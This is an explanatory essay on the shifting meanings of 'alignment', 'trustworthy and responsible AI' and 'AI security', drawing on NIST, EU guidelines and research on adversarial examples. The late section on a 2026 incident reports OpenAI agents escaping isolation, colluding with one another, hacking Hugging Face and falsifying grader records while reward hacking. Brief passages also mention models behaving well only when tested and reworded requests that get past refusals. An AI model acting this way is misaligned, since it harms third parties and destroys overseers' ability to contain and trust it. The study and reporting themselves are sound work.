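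The claim that "alignment" then broadened too has better support. The forum essay *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* prefers "alignment" to "safety" but describes it as "sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill". A comment on *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes Rob Bensinger, who had helped pass Russell's phrase on to Yudkowsky. Bensinger liked "AI alignment" for the technical side of getting good outcomes, but noted that this conflicted with how Russell and Christiano used the term. For the whole project, he accepted "AGI existential safety" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Krueger recalls a researcher who recently told him that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

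People who use Yudkowsky's definition are in an awkward position to complain about the word's later use, as their critics in the community have pointed out. Like "making the future go well", the definition describes what nearly every AI researcher could already claim to be doing. But although it allowed for many methods, it covered only *advanced* systems, while the later use applies the word to whatever chat model a company is about to release. People who want the label to pick out work on catastrophic risk have therefore lost something, even if the label was always vague. Ren and colleagues' finding that alignment benchmarks mostly tracked general capability gives this complaint some further support.

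Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that restating alignment concepts for machine learning researchers also harmed the alignment community's own ideas. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, he regrets the effort he and others put into it. (An ontology here is the set of concepts a group uses to describe its subject.) One of his examples is "goal misgeneralization", which refers to a model learning a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach. The name suggests that the training data pick out one correct goal, but Ngo thinks the real difficulty is that "correct" isn't well defined. He credits machine learning researchers with making alignment researchers more precise, and allows that restating some ideas in their terms may have led to interesting experiments. His view is a participant's judgement, and other researchers dispute parts of it, but it identifies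 a harm that counting new papers or colleagues would not reveal.

### Two hard cases

Four senses of the word are now in use.

| Sense | When a system is aligned | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Its objective matches human values | Household robots; learning values from behaviour | Getting better at a given objective |
| AI alignment, broad sense | It is advanced, and running it produces good outcomes | Choosing its goals; forecasting its abilities | Systems that are not advanced |
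| Intent alignment | It is trying to do what its operator wants | Judging when to ask the operator | Knowledge and skill; deciding what is right; secure boxes |
| Tuning of language models | Its outputs match what people expect | Following instructions; training on rankings | What the model is trying to do |

They differ on two examples. In one, a developer tunes a chat model on people's rankings, and the only effect is more helpful answers. In the other, a system faithfully serves a user who wants to hurt someone.

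| Sense | Is the helpfulness work alignment? | Is the harmful user's system aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Yes, if the model learns more about what people value | No |
| AI alignment, broad sense | Only if it carries over to advanced systems | No |
| Intent alignment | Only if the model tries to help more than before | Yes, if the user is the operator |
| Tuning of language models | Yes | Unclear |

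A commenter on the forum post *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* classed work on making GPT better at understanding and following instructions as capability work, and expected general agreement outside companies such as OpenAI. Krueger's account of GPT-3 suggests that this classification is hasty. If a clever prompt could already get equally good answers from the untuned model, the tuning mainly changed how the model uses abilities it already had, which is close to what Christiano meant by alignment. If no prompt could, the tuning probably added knowledge or skill, and the improvement falls outside his definition. Developers can run that comparison, but it gives only indirect evidence about what a model is "trying" to do, and a single round of tuning may both change how the model uses its existing abilities and add new ones.

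"Aligned" has no definite meaning until somebody names the operator whose wishes count. In the invented test paper, the developer intends the chat model to refuse a harmful request, but an adversary rewords the request until the model complies. The model's behaviour then fits what the adversary wants and conflicts with what the developer wants. The textbook's account has a similar gap. It describes the problem as outputs that do not fit the goals users intend, so the model that complies would count as aligned. But it also gives the ultimate aim as models that are both helpful and safe, and the same model would not meet that aim.

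*AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes splitting the term into "aimability", which is getting a system to do what its owner or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft", which is choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. It estimates that almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability. If so, most of what researchers publish as alignment would help a malicious developer about as much as a well-meaning one.

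### The safety engineers' objection

Safety engineers make a more general version of this point. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that value alignment is a kind of *system requirement*, a statement of what a system must do to satisfy the intent or needs of the people it serves. A system can meet all its requirements and still harm people or its surroundings, so evidence that it does what people intended cannot establish that it is safe.

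Her example is an automated car that is required to move into the appropriate lane before a turn. The car could meet this requirement by swerving across traffic, so the engineers add a safety requirement that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. They derive this limit by asking what could go wrong when the car does its job. Studying whether the car faithfully serves its passenger would not have produced it.

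Khlaaf argues that including "harm nobody" among the developer's intentions would not remove the need for a risk assessment, because complex systems still cause unforeseen harm when they meet well-intentioned specifications. She concludes that alignment is not sufficient for safety and should not count as a subset of it.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, ask who decides how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, recommended an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that technologists should estimate such risks and that a democratic society should decide which ones to accept. A claim that a model is aligned normally includes no such threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse the AI industry and safety organizations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they keep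 the engineers' terms but change the definitions, which makes lower standards look like the established ones. Their claim about the effects of this, especially in military uses of AI, goes well beyond the point about definitions and needs its own evidence.

One reply to Khlaaf's objection draws on Yudkowsky's bridge comparison. Under his definition, an advanced system that does what it is told and hurts people is not aligned, so the objection would apply only to definitions based on intent. But "aligned" then names the result that engineers want to establish, and somebody still has to assess the risks to find out whether a particular system is aligned.

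A better reply is that alignment does not establish safety, but safety may be hard to establish without it. Christiano allows that an aligned assistant can misread instructions, cause side effects and even build an unaligned AI by mistake. But risk assessment depends heavily on watching how a system behaves, and Krueger reports a common worry that smarter AIs may "play nice" while people are checking them. Good test results would then be weak evidence about later behaviour. If a system might try to pass its tests, unlike the software that keeps a car in its lane, then what it is trying to do is itself a hazard, and engineers would need alignment research to assess it.

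This reply undermines Khlaaf's claim that alignment should not even be part of safety, but it does not refute her main argument, which Krueger largely accepts. He separates alignment from "assurance", the problem of telling whether a system is trustworthy, and says that developers who call a model aligned mean only that it seems aligned to them.

### Alignment in both directions

Academic use has moved well beyond the four senses. Shen and colleagues define *bidirectional human-AI alignment* as two connected processes. The first aligns AI with humans by building what people want into how a system is trained, steered and customized. The second aligns humans with AI by helping people understand, criticize, work with and adapt to it. The review behind this definition sorted more than 400 alignment papers under 27 dimensions, with many papers on some dimensions and very few on others. A course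 that teaches office workers to spot a chatbot's mistakes could count as alignment in this sense, but not under Christiano's definition, because the course doesn't change what the chatbot is trying to do.

The NeurIPS tutorial also applies the label to older research. One part covers jury learning, a 2022 method for deciding whether an online comment is toxic. The user specifies a jury, for example one with a certain share of parents or of liberals, and a model predicts how each juror would vote. In a field evaluation, the juries that participants chose changed 14% of a standard model's classifications. The title of the jury learning paper did not mention alignment, but the tutorial presents the method as a case of aligning a model with people who disagree. The tutorial also includes Yoshua Bengio's safety argument for a design he calls Scientist AI.

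Economists have taken up the word too. The organizers of a workshop on incentives and alignment, scheduled for July 2026, defined alignment broadly as the correspondence between AI behaviour and human goals. They invited work on pricing schemes, contract design and collusion between algorithms. Under this definition, two companies' pricing programs that learn to keep prices high could be an alignment problem, even if each does exactly what its owner wants. AAAI now also has a special track on alignment.

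Keyword searches for alignment research can return many papers on other topics. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) started its survey with 37,260 abstracts in language research. A keyword search that required at least two matches left 1,089, and removing groups of papers on plainly different topics, such as medical text and code generation, left 790. Annotators read the titles and abstracts of these and judged that 497 focused on alignment, so more than a third were about something else. The annotators also needed an "underspecified" category for abstracts that did not clearly state what the model was supposed to be aligned with.

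*The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) explains why researchers can't leave the meaning of "alignment" open for long. It borrows the idea of an empty signifier from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau and applies it to "alignment", a term so abstract that people can share it without agreeing on what it means. To train a model, though, a developer has to turn the abstraction into data. Someone must choose the people who rank the answers and tell them what to prefer, and asking them to prefer the more helpful answer will produce a different model from asking them to prefer the less harmful one.

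## "Trustworthy machine learning" and "responsible AI"

"Trustworthy" refers to a group of model properties, such as robustness, privacy and explainability, while "responsible" describes the conduct of the people who build and use the model. Suppose two hospitals buy the same model for reading chest X-rays. One tests it on its own patients, trains its doctors to overrule it and names a person who answers for its mistakes, while the other starts using it without doing any of this. The model has the same properties in both hospitals, but only the first is using it responsibly.

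Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, warn that people mistake "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" for synonyms. They use "responsible AI" for the ethical and legal use of a system, including who can audit it and who is liable for it. They use "trustworthy AI" for a wider scheme that also includes technical requirements such as robustness and explainability. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar division in its AI Risk Management Framework. One part lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system, and the other describes how organizations should govern, map, measure and manage risk.

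The boundary is not strict in practice. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also define a "responsible AI *system*" as one that ensures auditability and accountability in line with its specifications and applicable regulations. This makes conduct sound like a property of the software, but a program can't be held accountable for its mistakes. At most, it can keep a record that helps an auditor find out who should be.

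### The European and American lists

On 8 April 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission presented a definition of trustworthy AI after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. According to the Commission's summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements. After a trial with outside organizations, the group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist in July 2020.

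The American list, in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), also has seven entries, but they divide the subject differently.

| Concern | EU expert group (2019) | NIST (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the system works | Part of technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable |
| Danger to life, health or property | Part of technical robustness and safety | Safe |
| Attacks and unexpected events | Part of technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient |
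| Personal data | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Discrimination | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Understanding the system | Part of transparency | Explainable and interpretable |
| Answering for results | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | No separate entry |
| Society and nature | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate entry |

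The largest differences are in the last two rows. NIST recommends that people be able to intervene in a system or shut it down, but treats this as a means to safety. The European experts made human oversight a requirement in its own right. They also wanted AI to benefit future generations and take other living beings into account, so a model that serves its users perfectly could still fall short because of the electricity it uses.

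NIST is more specific about engineering. A model that is accurate but easy to hack meets one of NIST's criteria and fails another, whereas both facts fall under a single European requirement. NIST also calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition for trustworthiness. A fair, private and transparent model that doesn't work is therefore not trustworthy. (NIST is revising the framework, so the American list may change.)

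Companies write their own definitions of trustworthiness. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by employees of the chip company NVIDIA, defines it as a system's ability to behave reliably under real-world conditions and governance constraints. Its components are safety, security, and assurance practices such as testing and auditing. Fairness is not a separate component because the paper counts bias as a safety problem. If a program rejects job applicants because they belong to a minority, NIST would classify the fault under fairness, while this framework would classify it under safety. Developers who call their models trustworthy may therefore have tested them for different things.

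### A conference for trustworthy machine learning

"Trustworthy" became part of a conference's name in 2022, when Nicolas Papernot invited papers for the *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the first edition of the conference now called SaTML (Papernot, 2022). Papernot and his co-chair, Patrick McDaniel, were both known for research on attacks against machine learning. The conference would study the inherent vulnerabilities and the robustness of machine learning systems, and help develop "a unified, coherent scientific community" for building trustworthy systems.

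The first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning took place in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023. Its call for papers listed data curation, attacks and defences, forensic analysis of machine learning systems, verification of their properties, privacy, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability, and the safe integration of machine learning into larger systems. Alignment was not on the list. The organizers said the list was not exhaustive, so a paper on reward hacking was not ruled out, but it would not have fitted obviously under any of the listed topics.

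The conference was later held in Toronto and Copenhagen, according to dblp's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)*, and then in Munich in March 2026. IEEE's call for the Munich edition gave the scope as the security, privacy and fairness of learning algorithms and systems, and its example topics no longer included accountability or transparency. Konrad Rieck, who leads a research group on machine learning and security in Berlin, was one of the two programme chairs, according to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions*.

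SaTML is thus much narrower than either official list of properties. Wyllie, a student who reported on the second edition in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*, calls it "a home for machine learning security research", and the calls for papers support that description. Privacy and fairness researchers are welcome, but the organizers describe the subject mainly in terms of vulnerabilities. The invented test paper would fit well because it covers both an attack and a fairness problem.

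Other organizers have applied "trustworthy" to alignment. *TrustNLP*, a workshop on language processing, lists fairness and the alignment of language models together in its topics. The organizers of *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, a 2026 workshop, want models that are interpretable, robust and aligned. However, the misalignment they describe concerns how models represent new tasks and kinds of data, rather than models pursuing the wrong goal.

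### "Responsible AI" in companies and universities

Governments use "responsible" mostly for things that people do. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023) quotes a commitment to a shared understanding of responsible AI "design, development, deployment, and use", which are all human activities. It lists the United States, Britain, China and Japan among the countries with such aims.

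Companies have used "responsible AI" in the names of teams. Google has had a research group called Responsible AI, and Microsoft set up an Office of Responsible AI to write and oversee its internal rules. The name suits a company because a company controls its own conduct. It can require a review before every release even if nobody knows how to prove that a model is fair. But a company can follow its procedure faithfully and still release a harmful model, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the review was serious.

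The label can also bring in people who would not call themselves machine learning researchers. Beth Coleman, a professor at the University of Toronto, works on civic engagement, urban data and the generative arts. According to her biography in *The terminology of AI regulation* (Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele), she was also a visiting researcher with Google's group. Her career is only one example, so it is weak evidence about the whole field.

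Universities also use the name. New York University has a Center for Responsible AI, and several of Herrera-Poyatos's co-authors work at a data science institute at the University of Granada. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe responsible AI as combining AI, law and philosophy, and take much of its content from the European Union's AI Act. The act classifies uses such as scoring exams and sorting job applications as high-risk, and developers must have these systems assessed before selling them in Europe. Research on responsible AI therefore includes how to audit a system and who is liable when it fails.

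But some of responsible AI is ordinary machine learning. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues want a responsible system to recognize an input unlike anything in its training data and either warn the user or decline to make a prediction. Amodei and colleagues proposed much the same ability in 2016 as part of AI safety, under the name "distributional shift". NIST would put it under validity, reliability or resilience, which are among its characteristics of trustworthy AI. A student who improves the detection of unfamiliar inputs could accurately call the work responsible AI, AI safety or trustworthy AI.

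### Counting papers by their words

One technical problem can go under several labels, so the words in a paper are an uncertain guide to its subject. Probasco, Toney and Curlee, who worked at CSET, tested how reliable those words are. They named their study after a character in *The Princess Bride* who tells a companion that a word he keeps using doesn't mean what he thinks it means. They worried that policymakers and researchers were making the same mistake with words such as "safety" and "bias".

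They took their search terms from NIST's framework. They dropped "valid" and "accurate", because nearly every machine learning paper aims for valid or accurate results, and added "trust". This left 13 keywords, along with variants such as "safe" for "safety":

- accountability, transparency, explainability and interpretability
- reliability, robustness, resilience, safety and security
- bias, fairness, privacy and trust

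They then searched the titles and abstracts of 2,324,124 papers from 2010 to 2021 that CSET's software had classified as AI research. The search was in English, so it missed most work in other languages. It found at least one keyword in 322,209 papers, or about 14%. The number of these papers grew faster than AI research as a whole, especially after 2016.

That looks like a large and growing field of trustworthy AI. To see what the papers were about, Probasco and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each keyword, 650 in all.

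| Keyword | Share about the quality in AI systems that policymakers have in mind | What many of the others were about |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The vast majority | |
| Resilience | Two-thirds | Supply chains, climate change, the health of pigs |
| Reliability | More than half | Making other things reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine |
| Safety | About half | Using AI to make building sites, factories or medicine safer |
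| Security | About a third | Using AI for cybersecurity; food security as a motive for monitoring crops |
| Bias | About a third | The "weights and biases" inside a model, or the assumptions that let it learn |

"Detection Algorithm of Safety Helmet Wearing Based on Deep Learning" has "safety" in its title but is not about whether the detector itself is safe. The figure for bias is less certain than it appears in the table, because the study's summary describes the two uses as evenly split.

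Even the papers that used a keyword in NIST's sense often did little research on the property. Many with "reliability" in the abstract only reported that their method gave reliable results. Authors tended to use "robustness" to say that one method was more robust than another. Most of the papers that used "accountability" discussed the concept or its importance but did not propose a way to hold anyone accountable.

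Probasco and colleagues also looked at calls for papers from 11 major AI conferences between 2019 and 2023. The organizers consistently used the keywords in NIST's sense, but the most popular keywords differed from those in the research papers. "Reliability", the most frequent keyword in the papers, did not appear in the conferences' topic lists. "Fairness" appeared in none of the calls in 2019 and six in 2023, while "safety" went from none to two. In 2023 ICML listed accountability, causality, fairness, privacy and robustness as examples under the heading "Trustworthy Machine Learning", while NeurIPS put fairness, privacy and safety under the social and economic aspects of machine learning.

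Anyone who measures the field by its vocabulary therefore has to correct for two kinds of error. Let N be the number of papers that contain a keyword, p the share of them that are really about the topic, and r the share of all papers on the topic that contain the keyword. The number of papers on the topic is then

N · p / r.

Suppose 10,000 papers contain "safety" and half of them (p = 50%) are about the safety of AI systems. If 80% of all papers on that topic use the word (r = 80%), there are 6,250 papers on the topic. If only 25% use it, there are 20,000. The hand review roughly estimates p for each keyword, but only for highly cited papers from one year, and Probasco and colleagues do not claim that these represent the rest. The review does not estimate r. "Alignment" was not a keyword, so a paper about a model that exploits its reward function would have counted only if its title or abstract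 included one of the 13 keywords.

Trends in these counts are also unreliable, since growing demand for helmet detectors on building sites could raise the count for "safety" without any change in research on safe AI. The search was for the names of properties, so the 14% doesn't measure how many researchers describe their own work as "trustworthy AI". Probasco and colleagues warn readers against treating their counts as counts of papers on trustworthy AI. An analyst can improve on raw counts by reading a random sample of the matches to estimate p, and by starting from a set of papers already known to be on the topic to estimate r. CSET's citation-based method doesn't rely on the keyword.

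### A label for people who disagree

The best argument for both labels is that people can use them without settling their disagreements. A privacy researcher, an expert on discrimination law and someone who worries about human extinction can all want AI to be trustworthy. The European group brought together people with such different concerns. CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies risks of extinction and collapse, reported that its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was one of the group's 52 experts, who came from companies, non-profit groups and academia. Two of the centre's researchers also advised the group. The same mix of people probably would not have agreed to write guidelines for "existential safety".

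Fairness and privacy are central topics in "trustworthy" machine learning, although Hendrycks and colleagues set them aside when they defined the problems of ML safety. Funders can use the broader labels to support several communities without endorsing any one community's forecast.

Most researchers, however, seem to have studied the listed properties one at a time. Of the papers that Probasco and colleagues found, 88% mentioned only one of the 13 keywords, though some of these probably dealt with a second property in other words. The other 12% come to about 39,000 papers, or under 2% of the AI research they searched. The properties seem to have been grouped together mainly in policy documents and conference calls for papers.

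### When the properties conflict

Studying the properties separately is a problem partly because improving one can damage another. According to NIST, making a model easier to interpret may expose private data or lower its accuracy. When data are scarce, protecting privacy can reduce accuracy in ways that affect fairness.

As a simplified example of the last case, suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and 20% of each group have a certain disease. A developer uses a common method of protecting privacy, which is to add random noise to the count of sick patients in each group so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record is included. The noise typically changes each count by about 10. The majority's count might go from 2,000 to 2,010, which hardly changes the estimated rate, while the minority's might go from 20 to 30,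 which raises the estimate from 20% to 30%. Both groups get the same privacy protection, but the model's estimate is much less reliable for the minority.

NIST writes that analysing trade-offs like the hospital's can show how large they are, but that the analyses "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". It says that whether to accept a trade-off depends on the values at stake in each setting, and asks organizations to justify their choice openly.

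According to NIST, a system's other qualities matter little unless it is valid and reliable, and risks of serious injury or death need the most urgent attention. NIST also describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics. Using this as a rule to compare systems would require a common scale on which a 5 for privacy means the same as a 5 for fairness, and nobody has one. With such a scale, the rule would favour a model that scores 5 out of 10 for privacy, fairness and explainability over one that scores 9, 9 and 3, even though the second has the higher average (7 against 5). NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement.

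A fixed ranking of these properties would be wrong for some systems, because their importance depends on the use. Explainability, for example, matters a lot in a model that helps a judge and very little in one that recommends films. Unranked lists are therefore reasonable guidance for an organization working on a particular system, but they are less help to a reviewer or funder who has to compare research with no particular use in mind. If one team makes models more private and less fair, and another does the reverse, both can claim to have advanced trustworthy machine learning, and the term gives no basis for deciding which result is worth more.

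### A private, fair and explainable model with the wrong goal

Coleman and colleagues treat trust as a social relation. They use John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. By this definition, an agent's goals are central to whether anyone should trust it. Yet neither the European nor the American list has an entry for pursuing the right goal.

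Suppose a hospital wants fewer patients to fall ill again after they go home. Its developer cannot measure this directly, so it trains a model to choose the follow-up care that leads to the fewest readmissions in the hospital's own records. The model learns to refer patients to a clinic in the next city, because patients who relapse there go to a different hospital. The developer protected the patients' data during training, and the model makes these referrals equally often for every group and reliably under varied conditions. A doctor who asks why the model chose the clinic gets the correct explanation that the referral lowers the expected number of readmissions.

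The model meets the criteria for robustness, privacy, fairness and explainability, the properties most researchers have in mind when they call their work trustworthy ML. NIST's full list covers the case better because it includes validity. NIST takes its definition of validation from an international standard, which defines it as objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. The model is valid if the hospital wrote its requirement as "fewer recorded readmissions". But if the hospital wrote "fewer patients fall ill again" and telephoned former patients to check, the model fails, and NIST would not call it trustworthy without validity. The list therefore covers the case only if somebody has already stated the goal correctly and found a way to measure it, and doing so is a large part of what Russell meant by the value alignment problem.

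Human oversight, which is on the European list, gives the hospital another chance to catch the problem. But a doctor who reviews the referrals one at a time will see a sensible clinic and a true explanation in each, because the pattern shows up only when someone compares many referrals and checks where the patients went afterwards.

Responsible conduct could lead someone to question the developer's choice of target. NIST advises organizations to involve subject-matter experts in designing and interpreting tests, and a nurse might well point out that a patient who relapses elsewhere is still ill. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues' definition of a responsible system is less useful at this stage, because it measures a system against its specifications, and here the specification itself is wrong. After some patients had already suffered, auditability would help investigators trace the referrals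 to the choice of target and establish who is accountable for it.

A model that behaves well only during tests could pass validation even against the right requirement. NIST recommends that organizations keep monitoring a system after release and stay able to shut it down, but monitoring works only if the bad behaviour appears in something they monitor. NIST defines interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of its designed purpose, which leaves open whether the model is pursuing that purpose at all.

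## "AI security" and the robustness community

Computer security researchers mostly study people who want to cause harm and who try another attack when a defence stops them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two labels by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing *unintended* harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as its ability to withstand *intentional* attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

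They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice can attach a checksum, a number computed from the message. Bob recomputes it from what he receives, and if the two numbers differ, he knows that noise has changed something. The checksum is useless against Eve, who intercepts the message, alters it and attaches a fresh checksum. To stop her, Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key shared only with Bob. A method that works well against accidents can fail completely against an adversary because an adversary, unlike noise, reacts to the defence.

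Lin and colleagues classify adversarial examples, corrupted training data and model theft as security problems, and distributional shift, alignment, bias and existential risk as safety problems. Hendrycks and colleagues used "robustness" in 2021 to cover both adversaries and unusual events, which this classification separates. The distinction can also affect funding. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems, for example, excluded work on adversaries.

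### A user who simply asks

Misuse is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues separate safety failures from security failures by intent. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data and a user relies on it, they call that a safety failure. If an attacker tricks the chatbot into ignoring its filters and writing malicious code, they call that a security failure.

Suppose two people ask a chatbot in the same words how to open a locked car without the key. One has locked herself out of her car, and the other wants to steal one. The chatbot answers both. The thief intends harm, as an attacker would, but he hasn't attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations. He also leaves intact its confidentiality, integrity and availability, the properties that security researchers traditionally protect. The definition of safety doesn't clearly fit his case either, because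 the thief intended the theft but the developer didn't, and the definition doesn't specify whose intention counts.

The developer can't tell which user is the thief and has to choose one response to both. Sorting cases by intent doesn't help a company decide whether its safety or security team should build the safeguard, though it may help an investigator afterwards. Lin and colleagues' summary of chatbots has the same overlap. It lists keeping the model from producing inherently harmful instructions under safety, and stopping attackers who bypass the filters to get harmful content under security. In the invented test paper, a harmful request that succeeds in plain words would be a safety failure and a reworded one that succeeds would be a security failure, even if the model gives the same answer to both.

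A narrower definition avoids the problem. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Lin and colleagues quote, defines security as resilience to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's code. It counts malicious use as a safety matter. Under this definition, the thief's question is clearly a safety problem. But the definition also excludes most criminal misuse from "AI security", the term the British government now uses for such misuse.

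### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 is a harder test, because the attacker was the AI system under evaluation. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) could attack computer programs. In ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

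Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

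For Hugging Face this was plainly a security incident, since an intruder had exploited weaknesses in its systems. The definitions suggest it was not one for OpenAI, because nobody had attacked its model or told it to attack anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Lin and colleagues' examples of adversaries are hackers, criminal organizations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders. If only people can be adversaries, OpenAI had a safety failure of the same general kind as a checksum error.

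The agents believed that an automated grader would read the record of their actions, and they worked on ways to falsify it. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, all of them apparently small tests. Whether or not the agents had intentions in the human sense, they changed their approach when something blocked them, so OpenAI needed defences against an adversary, like those Alice needs against Eve, rather than defences against random noise.

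OpenAI, however, attributes much of the behaviour to reward hacking, which safety researchers had already included in the 2016 list of accident problems. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to METR, the agents had already worked out the hidden data for their tasks but thought the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in and could have submitted the data they already had.

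METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain than its account of what they did. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were looking for test solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the grader. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. There were over a thousand very long records, too many for them to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. METR also had no access to the main research model, and OpenAI chose the dates under investigation. The break-in itself is not in doubt, because Hugging Face had detected and disclosed it before OpenAI announced its involvement.

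People applied both "security" and "AI safety" to the incident from the start. OpenAI filed its July announcement under "Security" and called the event an unprecedented cyber incident. In the same announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the event proved a point about how to solve "AI safety". By August OpenAI was calling the agents' behaviour misaligned, and it announced measures from both fields, including stricter alignment requirements, better isolation and tighter access to its models.

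### From spam filters to adversarial examples

Attacks on machine learning are older than today's neural networks. In a 2025 position paper now titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues mention work from 2004 on getting spam past a filter. They also cite Barreno and colleagues, who asked "Can machine learning be secure?" at a computer security symposium in 2006.

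The work that most machine learning researchers know came from image recognition. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) singles out two papers. In the first, from 2014, Szegedy and colleagues changed photographs too slightly for people to notice, and a neural network then confidently classified a school bus and a dog as ostriches. They presented this as one of several curious properties of neural networks. In the second, from 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues described the problem in more detail and offered an explanation. Their paper had more than 6,000 citations by 2022.

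Researchers then turned the curiosity into a precise problem. Let x be an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, y its correct label, and f the model. The loss L is a number that gets larger as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes

L(f(x + δ), y)

as large as possible, on condition that no pixel changes by more than a small limit, typically 8/255. That is about 3% of the range from black to white. Because pixel values can change gradually, a program can calculate which small change to each pixel would raise the loss, make those changes, and repeat. A defence succeeds on an image if no permitted change leads to a wrong label. Researchers can therefore compare two defences by a single number, the share of test images that the model still gets right under the strongest attack anyone can find.

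Even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved, according to Rando and colleagues, and many published evaluations of defences still lack rigour.

### Two reasons to study attacks

Safety researchers adopted adversarial examples quite early. In 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers listed adversarial inputs among the problems that robustness research should address.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons for studying defences. One is that somebody may attack the system. Another is that robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary test scores miss, because an adversary can often reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to random guessing. The second reason applies even without a real attacker, which helps explain the attraction for safety researchers. They can use an imaginary attacker as a stress test, to find the inputs on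 which a model fails worst before those inputs come up in use.

For a security researcher, the first reason is usually the main one. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that the difficulties of protecting machine learning are in many ways not unique to it. Learned models behave unpredictably and are hard to interpret, but security researchers already deal with intermittent bugs and huge programs that nobody fully understands. The paper concludes that systems security should expand to cover learned models. A researcher who thinks this way may look for protection outside the model. For example, a bank could have an employee confirm large payments, so that an attacker who fools the fraud detector would also have to fool the employee.

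Many people who work on attacks seem to regard themselves as security researchers for this reason. They have published some of their best-known results at security venues such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and USENIX Security, and since 2023 they have also had SaTML. Where they publish is only indirect evidence of how they see their field, and nobody seems to have surveyed them about it. Some clearly work in both security and safety. Nicholas Carlini, for example, wrote several of the standard papers on attacks and helped to draw up the 2021 list of ML safety problems. He also co-wrote the position paper with Rando, and is one of two Anthropic employees among its four authors.

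Safety researchers gained a precisely defined problem and a strict way of testing solutions from this contact. Security researchers expect anyone who proposes a defence to attack it with methods designed specifically to defeat it, since a real adversary would do the same. Robustness and security researchers gained new systems to study, jobs at AI companies and some new funding. Lin and colleagues, for instance, thank the National Science Foundation as well as Schmidt Sciences, which gave them a "Safety Science" award. It is unclear how much the shared label contributed to these gains, because companies with hundreds of millions of chatbot users would probably have hired people who know how to attack chatbots anyway.

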